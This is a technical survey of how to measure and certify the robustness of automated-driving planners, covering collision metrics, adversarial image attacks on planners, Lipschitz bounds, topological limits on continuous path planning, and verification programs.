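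Time to collision, an older measure, divides the gap between two vehicles by the speed at which it closes. It assumes that both keep their current velocity, so it is infinite unless the vehicle behind is faster. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) instead calculates what would happen if the leading vehicle braked and the follower kept accelerating until its driver reacted. This hypothetical led to a collision in 14.7% of all car-following frames. The share was 14.3% among frames that time to collision classed as safe at a threshold of 1.5 seconds, so a safe rating barely lowered the risk. To turn this yes-or-no result into a measure of the smallest change that causes a collision, a tester could look for the gentlest braking that still leads to contact.

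The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric, or MPrISM, lets the other road user do its physical worst and measures how soon a collision could follow. Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, define it as a game between the car and one other road user. The other road user picks the actions that make their distance after n time steps as small as possible, and the car picks those that make it as large as possible:

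h(n) = min over the other's actions, max over the car's actions, of their distance after n steps

MPrISM returns the earliest time at which h(n) falls to the distance that counts as a collision, or the end of the look-ahead period if it never does. It repeats this calculation for every other road user and keeps the shortest time.

Suppose a car follows another at a gap of 5 metres, both at 20 metres per second. The leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the follower at 6, with no room to swerve. If both brake fully at the same moment, the gap shrinks by ½ × 2 × t² = t² metres, so they collide after about 2.2 seconds. The time-to-collision metric is infinite at the start because the speeds are equal.

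In MPrISM, Weng and colleagues assume that at most one road user is hostile and the others cooperate. Without this assumption, a car with vehicles on all sides would almost always count as unsafe. They also assume that the car responds as well as physically possible, so the result does not depend on the planner under test. MPrISM can show that a situation left no escape, but not how a particular planner would have handled it.

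Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, compared MPrISM with two other metrics on simulated drives. They worked backwards from each crash to the moment when no evasive manoeuvre could have prevented it, and checked whether each metric had raised an alarm by then. MPrISM missed the fewest dangerous moments, as its pessimistic assumptions would suggest. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric had the best overall accuracy. It allows for evasive action by the car, but its assumptions about other vehicles are similar to those of time to collision.

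### The most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing measures a change by how improbable it is. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

Here each s is a state of the simulation, each a is the disturbance at one step, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The solution is the most likely way for the system to fail.

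A probability puts unlike changes, such as a pedestrian's sudden turn and a sensor error, on one scale. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, varied both for a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their model assumes that pedestrians on average hold their course and that sensor errors are on average zero. It measures each step's disturbance by the Mahalanobis distance, which for independent quantities is

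M = √(Σ aₖ² / σₖ²)

where σₖ² is the variance of quantity k. The assumed variance is 0.01 for a pedestrian's lateral acceleration and 0.1 for longitudinal acceleration. An acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared therefore has an M of 3 in the lateral direction but only 0.95 in the longitudinal. The result depends heavily on such assumptions, and Koren and colleagues leave a more realistic pedestrian model to future work.

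The search minimises the sum of log(1 + M) over all steps instead of maximising the probability itself, so it can rank a less likely failure above a more likely one. For example, one jolt with M = 3 adds log 4 ≈ 1.4 to the sum, while three small disturbances with M = 1 add 3 × log 2 ≈ 2.1, so the search ranks the jolt first. Under the normal distribution that the model assumes, the probability density at each step is proportional to exp(−M²/2), which makes the three small disturbances about 20 times as likely as the jolt.

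Koren and colleagues tested three starting positions, measured from the centre of the car's lane. The costs below are for the better of their two search methods:

| Starting position | Cost of the failure found | Who was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 62 | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.7 | Car |
| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides | 52 | Pedestrian |

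In the second case, the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. The car's driving model ignores people until they are in the road, so it reacted too late. The other two failures needed a pedestrian to turn towards the car, and they don't show how to improve the driving model. Koren and colleagues suggest restricting E to collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the original method tends to find unavoidable failures and repeat the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

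Finding only the most likely failure also doesn't show how many others are nearly as likely. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) therefore trained a generative model to sample varied sequences of sensor errors that cause two vehicles to collide at an intersection. Their planner uses these samples to avoid possible crashes, and it had fewer collisions and fewer delays than a standard driving model. They use "robustness" to mean the smallest distance between the two vehicles during a run, which measures the outcome rather than the size of the input change.

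### The attacker's effort

An attacker chooses disturbances deliberately, so a failure that would be rare by chance may still be easy to cause. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how hard it is for an attacker to find a disturbance that works. Its example is an altered stop sign, described by the strength of the printed pattern, the sign's height and three angles. The car's protection compares the output of two object detectors with a map of known stop signs and alerts the driver to suspicious disagreements.

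A guided search of 150 iterations found no disturbance that defeated this protection. Each simulation took about an hour, and the whole test took more than 10 days. That time applies only to one attacker's knowledge and search method, and a better search might succeed in a day. Molina-Markham and colleagues also found a group of disturbances on which the protection scored about the same as a dummy that never raised an alert. A fixed test set of only those disturbances would have shown no difference between the two.

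### What attacks and proofs establish

As with classifiers, an attack that causes a failure gives an upper bound on the smallest change that can cause one. In the first pedestrian scene, Koren and colleagues' other search method used about 600 times as many simulation steps, but the failure it found had a score of 131 instead of 62, where a higher score means a less likely failure. A tester with only that method would have greatly underestimated the probability of the most likely failure.

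A lower bound requires a proof that covers every change up to a certain size, so the 150 unsuccessful iterations in the stop-sign test do not provide one.

### A lower bound from score margins

For a candidate-scoring planner, the score margins lead to a lower bound. Let τ* be the chosen trajectory and τ a rival, and write the difference between their scores as

g(x) = s(x, τ*) − s(x, τ)

At the original input x, this difference is the score margin m. Let K be a Lipschitz constant of g, a limit on how much the difference can change per unit of input change. For any changed input x′,

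g(x′) ≥ m − K × ‖x′ − x‖

The right-hand side is positive as long as the change is smaller than m/K, so until then the rival cannot overtake τ*. The decision can only change if a rival with a different decision wins. If R is the set of those rivals, then

Δ_decision(x) ≥ min (m_τ / K_τ), for τ in R

Rival trajectories with the same decision as the chosen trajectory τ*, such as near-copies of it, do not lower the bound, even if one of them outranks τ*.

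Suppose a planner chooses to pass the van on the left. The table lists four rival plans, with input changes measured in the L∞ norm on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Rival | Decision | Margin m | Constant K | m / K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left, 30 cm further out | Same | 0.1 | 20 | 0.005 |
| Stop behind the van | Different | 0.6 | 30 | 0.020 |
| Move to the far lane | Different | 1.5 | 100 | 0.015 |
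| Pass on the left and clip the van | Same | 2.0 | 50 | 0.040 |

The decision distance is at least 0.015, or about 3.8/255. Moving to the far lane sets this bound. Its margin is larger than that of stopping, but its score difference can change faster. The same formula bounds the collision distance if R is the set of rivals that would hit something. If clipping the van is the only such rival, the bound is 0.040, or about 10/255. A perturbation of up to 8/255 therefore cannot cause a collision in this example, but it might change the decision.

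The decision bound can be improved because a rival with a different decision has to beat every candidate that shares the original decision, not just τ*. The far lane is 1.4 points behind the path 30 centimetres further out. If the constant for that pair is 70, the far lane needs a change of at least 1.4/70 = 0.020 to win, which raises the bound from 0.015 to 0.020.

A small enough K is hard to find. A simple method adds the constants for the two scores and multiplies the constants for successive parts of the network. If the image encoder has a constant of 500 and each score has a constant of 2 with respect to the encoder's output, K is at most (2 + 2) × 500 = 2,000. A margin of 0.6 then gives a bound of 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness step. The bound is valid but useless, since an ordinary digital image can't change by less than one step. A constant that holds only near x can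 be much smaller, but the resulting bound can't extend beyond the region where that constant holds. Randomized smoothing instead replaces the planner with one whose rate of change has a known limit.

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar expression but mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one. According to its theorem, a change in the encoder's output larger than m/(2L) is sufficient to switch the trajectory, where L limits how fast each score can change. Such a change is necessary but may not be sufficient, because L doesn't guarantee that the scores change at all. The formula for the pixel budget that causes a switch therefore gives a lower bound, although the paper presents it as an upper bound.

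The formula also assumes that the candidate trajectories stay fixed. Some planners adjust each candidate to the scene before scoring it, so a changed image can alter the winning trajectory even when the same candidate wins. A bound for such a planner must also limit how far this adjustment can move the trajectory.

### Pixel changes on four candidate-scoring planners

Bouzidi and colleagues' experiments give upper bounds on the smallest change that breaks a plan for four planners. Their attack, DERAIL, searches for small changes to the front camera image that push the plan towards unsafe driving, and it assumes full access to the planner's weights. They ran it on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, which simulates each plan and checks it for collisions and other faults. They also tested DERAIL with a patch, a coloured square pasted over a nearby vehicle in the image, at half that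 vehicle's width and height. The table shows at-fault collision rates before and after each attack.

| Planner | Candidates | All pixels, up to 8/255 | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a large set of candidate trajectories makes a planner easier to attack, because a greater number of dangerous trajectories score close to the selected one. The results don't support this as a general rule, since GTRS-Dense had the most candidates and the smallest rise in collisions under the pixel attack. The planners also compute scores differently, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the number of candidates.

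The choice of attack made a large difference. An earlier method, which tries to increase the planner's training error within the same pixel budget, left GTRS-Dense with a collision rate of 7.5%, slightly below its rate without any attack. A tester who used only that method would have concluded that the planner was safe at 8/255.

Bouzidi and colleagues also varied the budget for GTRS-Aug on a smaller set of scenes:

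| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 30.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Plans that leave the road | 25.3% | 39.2% | 43.0% | 45.6% | 46.8% |

In about 30% of these scenes, the collision distance is at most 2/255. This includes scenes where the planner collides without any attack, for which the distance is zero. The levelling-off above 16/255 reflects the limits of the search, which used 20 steps, and doesn't show that the remaining scenes are safe. With 50 steps, the attack reached a collision rate of 60.8% at a budget of 8/255. Every change within 8/255 is also allowed at 32/255, so the true rate at 32/255 must be at least 60.8%.

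The patch was much less effective than changes to the whole image. The results are not strictly comparable, because the patch tests include only scenes with a suitable vehicle 5 to 10 metres away. The changes also differ in size by any single norm, since a patch can alter a few pixels completely, while the whole-image attack alters every pixel slightly.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the gap to one patch having to work in many different frames, but another of their tests suggests that this is only part of the reason. A single fixed pattern over the whole front image raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7%, not far below the 44.3% for patterns fitted to each frame. The explanation is more convincing for GTRS-Dense, whose collision rate rose from 11.1% to only 15.2% with the fixed pattern, compared with 37.3% for fitted patterns. The patches were simulated, so these figures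 do not show how well a printed one would work on a real vehicle.

The paper's headline success rate of 100% on all four planners is weak evidence about safety, because it counts an attack as successful if the planner's overall score falls at all. The collision rates are much better evidence. On a single recorded drive, the success rate can only be 0% or 100%, and a patch of random colours had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug while the collision rate stayed at 16.7%. Over all the drives in the patch test, random patches had success rates of 42% to 55%, about what one would expect from small random changes in the score.

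One defence that Bouzidi and colleagues suggest is a geometric check of the chosen trajectory before the car follows it. If the check replaced any colliding plan with a stop, it could increase the collision distance without increasing the decision distance, since the attack could still make the car stop for no reason. The check would need a reliable source for the positions of other vehicles.

### Steering errors in degrees

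Planners that output steering and acceleration have no rival candidates and no margin. A tester has to choose a tolerance β, and the distance becomes

Δ_β(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖ subject to |F(x′) − F(x)| > β

where F is, for example, the steering angle. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, a method that first appeared in a journal in 2024, report results that fit this definition. UniAda looks for one faint pattern that, added to every frame of a driving video, shifts both steering and speed in a chosen direction. It compares each output with the network's own output on the original frame, so a network's ordinary errors do not count.

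The tests covered three networks and 14 short videos. The budget was 2 brightness steps out of 255 for simulated videos and 5 for real ones. The table shows the average steering error and the share of frames with an error above each tolerance.

| Network | Videos | Average error | Above 3.5° | Above 14° | Above 28° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Simulated | 29.2° | 96.3% | 89.5% | 45.4% |
| CILR | Simulated | 25.6° | 90.5% | 75.3% | 45.1% |
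| MotionTransformer | Real | 3.5° | 33.5% | 12.3% | 5.3% |

Measuring at several error tolerances is much more informative than DERAIL's single success rate. For CILRS, a perturbation of at most 2/255 is enough to cause a 3.5-degree steering error on 96.3% of frames and a 28-degree error on 45.4%. MotionTransformer looks much more robust, but it also receives information about motion between frames, which the attack left unchanged. As with DERAIL, the results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. A simple one-step attack with the same budget changed CILRS's steering by only 1.0 degree on average.

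These results also limit the robustness that a Lipschitz bound could guarantee. If the steering angle changes by at most K degrees per brightness step, Δ_β is at least β/K. For CILRS, a change of 2 steps caused an average error of 29.2 degrees, so K must be at least 14.6. With a tolerance β of 3.5 degrees, a bound that uses one K for all images cannot exceed 0.24 of a brightness step.

Neither Δ_β nor the average error measures how close a planner is to causing a collision. The tests were open-loop, and a 10-degree error could be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash beside a parked van. DERAIL comes closer to measuring danger because NAVSIM simulates each plan in the traffic scene. Like those tests, however, DERAIL tests single plans and does not let the planner correct itself.

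## Global robustness when the output is a continuous path

The distances to a changed decision or a collision are measured for one scene at a time, so a planner with large distances in every tested scene can still have a tiny one in an untested scene. A global property would cover all scenes, but a planner that has to choose a side of an obstacle cannot satisfy the strict version. Every usable definition therefore relaxes it.

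### Why only a constant classifier passes

Suppose a classifier meets the strict label version, so that inputs within ε of each other always share a label. If the input space is connected, a chain of inputs with steps no longer than ε links any two inputs. The label cannot change at any step, so the classifier gives every input the same label.

Izza and Marques-Silva illustrate this with a classifier trained on five numbers. It labels all five correctly and switches label at about 0.6946, which is 0.0054 from the training point 0.7. They also used a verification program to search five image networks for close pairs of inputs with different labels, with ε between 0.001 and 0.1. Nine of the eleven runs finished within the hour, and all nine found such a pair. The argument also covers inputs that change in steps, such as pixel brightness, if ε is at least one step.

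The label can change where the input space has a gap. There are no inputs between the instructions "turn left" and "turn right", so a planner can respond to them differently without violating the definition. An obstacle's position has no such gap because it varies continuously.

Leino and colleagues repair the definition by adding a reject output, ⊥, so that any chain of inputs from one label to another must cross a strip of rejected inputs at least ε wide. Ideally, the model would reject only inputs unlike any real data. That is plausible for handwritten digits, since few people write something halfway between a 3 and an 8. But an obstacle near the middle of a road is an ordinary scene, so a planner that rejected it would fall short of this ideal.

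### An obstacle on a seven-metre road

The limit that Katz and colleagues place on changes in scores can also be applied to paths. If two scenes differ by at most δ, the planned paths may differ by at most ε metres. This definition allows small shifts in the path, but it still fails for a car that has to pass an obstacle.

Suppose the road is 7 metres wide, the car 2.1 metres and the obstacle 1 metre, and the car must leave 0.5 metres of clearance. The two centres must be at least 1.05 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.05 metres apart as the car passes. Let o be the distance of the obstacle's centre from the left edge of the road, and y(o) the distance of the car's centre from that edge when the two are level. To stay on the road, the car must keep y(o) between 1.05 and 5.95 metres.

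- If o = 3, passing on the left would require y ≤ 0.95, which is off the road. The car has to pass on the right, so y(o) − o ≥ 2.05.
- If o = 4, passing on the right would require y ≥ 6.05, which is also off the road. The car has to pass on the left, so y(o) − o ≤ −2.05.

As the obstacle moves gradually from 3 to 4, y(o) − o starts positive and ends negative. If y(o) is continuous, so is y(o) − o, and by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero at some obstacle position in between. At that position, the car drives straight at the centre of the obstacle. A planner that always passes safely must therefore have a jump in y.

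Repeated halving gives a lower bound on the jump. With the obstacle at 3.5, the planner passes on either the left or the right, so one of the two half-metre intervals must have a pass on the right at one end and a pass on the left at the other. That interval can be halved in the same way, and so on. After ten halvings, the two obstacle positions are about a millimetre apart, but the car's passing positions still differ by at least 4.099 metres. In the limit, the jump is at least 4.1 metres.

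No tolerance ε below 4.1 metres can therefore hold over the whole road, however small δ is. The car's centre has only 4.9 metres of room to move, so a tolerance of 4.1 metres hardly restricts the planner. Testing a planner with the halving procedure also takes little computation, since about ten runs locate a switch to within a millimetre.

A network that outputs waypoints directly is usually a continuous function, so it cannot jump. If it never stops, it must come too close to the obstacle in some scenes. Let K be the most that y can change, in metres, per metre of obstacle movement, and let w be the width of the range of obstacle positions over which the car comes too close. Across that range, y has to change by at least 4.1 − w metres, so

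K × w ≥ 4.1 − w, which means w ≥ 4.1 / (K + 1)

The range is at least 10 centimetres wide with K = 40 and at least 37 centimetres wide with K = 10. In this example, a smoother network fails in more scenes. A candidate-scoring planner avoids this problem because it can switch from one safe trajectory to another.

### Farber's theorem

The same obstruction appears in robotics. Farber (2001), in *Topological complexity of motion planning*, considers a planner that takes a start A and a goal B in a space X of allowed configurations and returns a continuous path from A to B inside X. The space is assumed to be path-connected, meaning that a continuous path joins any two of its points. The planner is continuous if small changes in A and B always lead to small changes in the whole path. Farber proves that a continuous planner for all pairs exists if and only if X is contractible, meaning that X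 can shrink continuously to a single point without leaving itself.

If a continuous planner exists, it gives every point B a path from a fixed start A₀. Moving all the points back along their paths at the same time shrinks X to A₀. Conversely, if X can shrink to A₀, every point traces a path to A₀ as it does so. A continuous planner can then go from A to A₀ along A's path, and from A₀ to B along B's path in reverse.

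On a convex island without a lake, a planner that always takes the straight line is continuous. Farber's *Instabilities of Robot Motion* shows that no continuous planner exists if the island has a lake in the middle. If A stays fixed while B moves once around the lake, a continuous planner would have to stretch its path from A to B around the lake as B moves. When B is back where it began, the path would include an extra loop around the lake, but the planner must return the same path as at the start.

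The theorem does not quite cover the road example, because the obstacles in X are fixed and only the start and goal vary. A car that only drives forwards past a fixed obstacle could always pass on the right, and its plans would vary continuously. The jump on the 7-metre road is unavoidable because the obstacle can be anywhere across the road, and each side is blocked for some of the obstacle's positions.

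*Parametrized topological complexity of collision-free motion planning in the plane* (Cohen, Farber and Weinberger, 2020) treats the obstacle positions as part of the input. It calculates the minimum number of regions into which the set of inputs must be divided so that a continuous rule exists within each. For one robot in a plane with fixed obstacles, the minimum is two regions for a single obstacle and three for any larger number. If m obstacles can be anywhere, the minimum is m + 1, so ten movable cones require eleven regions. The result assumes point-sized robots and ignores timing, energy and sensing. It also covers every start and goal in an unbounded plane, so the count does not apply directly to a road.

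### Buridan's principle

A related result, *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984), is that no system can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. It is named after the ass that starves between two equally distant bales of hay because it can't choose. Lamport derives the principle from the assumption that a system's state at any later time is a continuous function of its initial state. He notes that this continuity follows mathematically for many systems of differential equations, and that physicists generally require it of a theory, but he does not prove it for every physical system.

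One of his examples is a driver approaching a tree in the middle of a road. If the driver keeps up speed, the car will hit the tree from some starting positions. If the driver can stop, the car can always avoid the tree, but it may wait in front of it for an arbitrarily long time.

A planner that runs on a digital computer can compare two scores and pick a side in a fixed number of steps. Lamport explains that digital circuits normally read voltages that are already clearly high or clearly low. A decision may still not finish in time when a continuous signal has to be converted to a digital one, for example in a video camera. With good circuit design, the probability of this falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short extra wait makes it negligible. The planner's output still jumps, however, because a program that decides on time does so by giving very different plans for almost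 identical inputs.

### A fallback stop

For a planner, stopping corresponds to a classifier's rejecting an input. Suppose the planner on the 7-metre road stops whenever the obstacle's centre is between 3.4 and 3.6 metres from the left edge. Then it never passes the obstacle on opposite sides in two scenes whose obstacle positions differ by at most 0.2 metres, so it is globally robust for ε = 0.2 under Leino and colleagues' definition.

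The drawback is needless stops, which PlanFuzz treats as failures. Both sides of the road are open whenever o is between 3.1 and 3.9, so the car could have passed the obstacle every time it stops. If the obstacle is equally likely to be anywhere across the road, the car stops needlessly in 0.2/7, or 2.9%, of scenes.

On a road 6 metres wide, the same robustness requires no extra stops. The right side is open only if o ≤ 2.9 and the left only if o ≥ 3.1. Between these values the car has to stop anyway, so a planner that stops only when it must is already globally robust for any ε below 0.2. Rejection adds unnecessary stops only when both sides are open for some of the same values of o.

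A stop solves the problem for labels, but not automatically when the difference between outputs is measured in metres. At 10 metres per second, a plan to pass ends 30 metres ahead after 3 seconds, and a plan to brake evenly to a halt ends 15 metres ahead. Switching between these plans at o = 3.4 is therefore another jump, of 15 metres. The driver in Lamport's example avoids such a jump by slowing down more the closer the starting position is to the point of indecision. The car then slows down in more scenes, including ones where the choice of side is fairly clear.

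Lamport writes that adding a rule to stop when undecided "merely pushes the decision back one level", because the driver still has to decide whether the case is undecided. Stopping also helps less when the choice is between going first and waiting. At a railway crossing, a car that arrives early enough crosses before the train, and one that arrives late waits. If the car's position depends continuously on its arrival time, some arrival times put it on the track when the train comes. A car turning across oncoming traffic has the same problem. A car approaching a tree is different because it can move in two dimensions, and the positions between passing left and passing right can include a safe stop in front of the tree.

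### Remembering the previous choice

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, show how the jump can cause a crash even if each side is safe. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated vehicle to steer past an obstacle to a target. It learned to pass on the left if it was left of the centre line and on the right otherwise. With measurement noise of 0.1, vehicles that started 0.15 to either side got past, but one that started on the line crashed. Noise kept changing the side on which the vehicle appeared to be, so its steering commands cancelled out and it drove straight ahead.

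Their remedy is hysteresis, which means the system keeps its current choice until there is a clear reason to change it. They train one policy for each side of the obstacle, let the regions where the policies apply overlap, and store the current choice in one bit. The vehicle switches only when it leaves its current policy's region. If the overlap is wider than the expected noise, the noise cannot make the choice flip back and forth. With this change, the vehicle cleared the obstacle from all five tested starting positions.

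On the 7-metre road, the planner could switch from right to left only when the obstacle appears beyond 3.7 metres, and back only when it appears below 3.3 metres. A position error of up to 0.1 metres in either direction can make a stationary obstacle appear to move by at most 0.2 metres, which is too little to cross both thresholds.

*Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) applies the same idea to a controller that estimates its position from camera images. The controller switches to the other side of the obstacle only when the cost of the current side is more than a fixed multiple, greater than 1, of the other side's cost. The paper proves that the vehicle avoids the obstacle and reaches the target, and argues that the guarantee extends to small measurement errors and occasional camera failures.

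When a planner has memory, the scene alone no longer determines the plan. With the obstacle at 3.5 metres, the car passes on the right or the left depending on where the obstacle appeared earlier. A test that compares two scenes has to set the stored choice to the same value in both. The planner also needs a rule for its first choice, and that rule is discontinuous.

### Choosing at random or returning several paths

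A planner can also choose the passing side at random, with probabilities that vary continuously with the obstacle's position. For example, the probability of passing on the right can fall steadily from 1 at o = 3.1 to 0 at o = 3.9. Moving the obstacle by 1 centimetre then changes the probability by only 1.25 percentage points, and every path the planner can choose is safe.

*Distributional Topological Complexity and LS-category* (2024) studies planners of this kind in general. The output is a probability distribution over a limited number of paths, and this distribution must vary continuously with the start and goal. *Intertwining category and complexity* (2024) states that if the space is not contractible, some inputs need at least two paths. *On the complexity of parametrized motion planning algorithms* (2025) extends the theory to changing external conditions and interprets the minimum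 number of paths as the least randomness a continuous planner needs.

However, only the probabilities are continuous. If the obstacle is at 3.5 metres and the same scene is run twice, the car passes on opposite sides half the time. A planner that chose a side at random ten times per second would also keep changing course, so it has to choose once and remember the choice. Randomness therefore lets a tester measure a continuous quantity, but it does not make individual drives more consistent.

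Another planner might return the set of all acceptable passing positions. When o reaches 3.1, passing on the left becomes acceptable and the set gains the point y = 1.05. The nearest position already in the set is y = 5.15, so the output still jumps by 4.1 metres if we measure change by the largest distance from a position in either set to the nearest position in the other.

A weaker requirement does hold. For any two obstacle positions up to 0.8 metres apart, at least one passing position is acceptable in both scenes, so a single plan could cope with the uncertainty about the obstacle's position. But the car can drive only one path, so another part of the system still has to choose it, and that choice can change abruptly.

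### Continuity within one decision

The least costly change is to compare paths only if they express the same decision:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ and the same decision ⇒ the paths differ by at most ε

The decision could be the homotopy class, as in a comparison of two driven paths. Suppose the planner passes an obstacle at position o on the right, at y = o + 2.05, when o is below 3.5, and on the left, at y = o − 2.05, otherwise. As long as the decision stays the same, the path moves by exactly as much as the obstacle, so the property holds with ε = δ.

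This is close to the definition of a motion planner in *Instabilities of Robot Motion*, which divides the inputs into separate regions with a continuous rule in each. The property is weak because it doesn't restrict what happens between regions. A planner that changed sides every 10 centimetres as the obstacle moved from 3.1 to 3.9 would also satisfy it.

Farber therefore also measures the order of instability, the largest number of regions that meet at a single input. If the order is three, an arbitrarily small error at that input can lead to any of three essentially different motions. The lowest possible order equals the minimum number of regions, so no design can remove the instability altogether.

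A tester can apply this idea by moving an obstacle across the road in steps of 1 centimetre and counting how often the planner changes sides. On the 7-metre road, one change is unavoidable, so if the planner changes sides three times, two of those changes are unnecessary.

### Averages and probabilities

Since the property can't hold everywhere, some researchers use averages or probabilities instead. For example, the mean adversarial distance is positive for the planner on the 7-metre road, even though the distance shrinks to zero as the obstacle approaches 3.5 metres.

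Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a probabilistic version of global robustness. Draw two inputs x and x′ at random from a distribution D, and consider only pairs that are within δ of each other. The network f is probabilistically robust if

Pr(‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k × ‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here k limits how fast the output may change, and ε is the accepted probability of a violation. The definition requires a continuous output, so it suits waypoints and steering angles. Mangal and colleagues intend it for settings without an attacker, where an unlikely failure may be acceptable.

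Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) use a slightly different definition for classifiers in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Their robustness risk is the share of inputs for which some change of up to size r violates the requirement.

The table shows all three measures for the planner that changes sides at 3.5 metres, with k = 2 and δ = r = 0.1 metres. For the risk, a violation is a change of side. The rows differ only in the distribution of obstacle positions.

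| Position of the obstacle's centre | Mean distance to a change of side | Close pairs that violate the limit | Scenes with a change of side within 0.1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere across the road | 1.75 m | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Within 1 m of either edge | 3.0 m | 0% | 0% |
| Within 0.5 m of the middle | 0.25 m | 5.3% | 20% |

A robustness percentage means little without a description of the test scenes, because the same planner looks perfect if the scenes contain only vehicles parked at the kerb and poor if they contain roadworks in the middle of the road.

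Reducing the size of the change, δ, from 0.1 to 0.01 metres lowers the share of violating pairs across the whole road from 0.7% to 0.07%, but the planner still jumps by 4.1 metres at the same place. An attacker who can place the obstacle would put it there, so none of these percentages limits the danger from deliberate interference.

Close pairs are also hard to find in realistic scenes. If a scene has ten independent quantities, each uniform between 0 and 1, two random scenes agree to within 0.1 in all ten about once in 16 million draws. Mangal and colleagues propose an algorithm that joins two copies of the network, computes regions that contain every violating pair, and samples mainly within those regions. It then corrects the result for the actual probability of each region. They had not tested the algorithm when they published the paper.

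Li and colleagues provide a statistical guarantee that the estimated risk lies within a chosen margin of the true risk, with a chosen confidence. By the standard bound they use, a margin of 1 percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 samples. Decictor needed 77.6 seconds per scenario, so this many samples would take nearly 17 days of simulation even if each scene needed only one run. In practice, each scene needs many runs, one for each change. To reduce the computation for classifiers, Li and colleagues estimate how the gap between scores varies around each input, and check the estimates with a slower method designed for rare events.

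They also let the tester tolerate a share t of bad changes around each input. With obstacles anywhere across the 7-metre road, 97.1% of scenes pass at t = 0 and 98.6% at t = 0.25. All of them pass at t = 0.5, because at most half of the changes around any scene lead to the other side. Plotting the pass rate against t is more informative than reporting one percentage, since a high t can hide the jump completely.

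For the input distribution, Li and colleagues recommend a program that generates meaningful inputs and stays well away from the true borders between classes. Generating meaningful inputs suits driving tests, because random arrangements of vehicles are rarely realistic. But staying away from the borders would leave out scenes in which two manoeuvres are about equally good, and those are where the planner jumps from one to the other. Izza and Marques-Silva add that a distribution inferred from a small sample can be wrong, and that an input with a low probability can still occur.

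### Proofs over whole regions

In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for networks with a few dozen nodes. Recent verification programs can handle larger networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the version of global robustness for continuous outputs to all pairs of close inputs in a box-shaped region. Its motivating example is adaptive cruise control, which should respond similarly to similar traffic.

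Their program, SABRE, runs two copies of the network and calculates limits on the difference between them, layer by layer. Most of the error in these limits comes from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Two copies of a unit with equal inputs have equal outputs, but when the input difference is known only to lie between −1 and 1, SABRE's approximation allows the outputs to differ by up to 0.5 even if the inputs are equal. SABRE removes this error by splitting the problem into one case where the difference is positive and another where it is negative. It repeats this for other units until it has proved every case, finds a real violation or runs out of time.

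On 817 problems, SABRE solved more cases and ran faster than methods that split on the units of one copy at a time. Its proofs are sound, but it can fail to prove a true property.

A better program cannot prove the property for the 7-metre road, because the property is false there for any safe planner that never stops. It could prove the property for a region where the obstacle stays left of 3.4 metres, and for another where the obstacle stays right of 3.6 metres. Cruise control is easier because a car following another in its lane can adjust its speed smoothly and does not have to choose a side.

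*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) still defines robustness in terms of labels but exempts outputs with low confidence, much as Leino and colleagues exempt rejected inputs. An earlier definition did not allow a small input change to turn a confident classification into a different one, even one with low confidence. Athavale and colleagues found this too strict for some networks that seemed secure. Their symmetric version requires two close inputs to share a label only if the network is confident about both.

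If obstacle positions may differ by 0.1 metres, the earlier definition requires low confidence from 3.4 to 3.6 metres, so that no confident choice lies within 0.1 metres of the switch. The symmetric version requires low confidence over only half that distance. If the car stops whenever its confidence is low, the symmetric version reduces needless stops from 2.9% to 1.4% of scenes.

The program, TwoSafe, verified networks with up to 500 ReLU units in a layer, compared with 15 for the best earlier method of verifying this kind of property. The test networks included one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors. These networks are classifiers, so the results would carry over most directly to a small network that chooses between manoeuvres.

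## Proving bounds on predicted and planned paths

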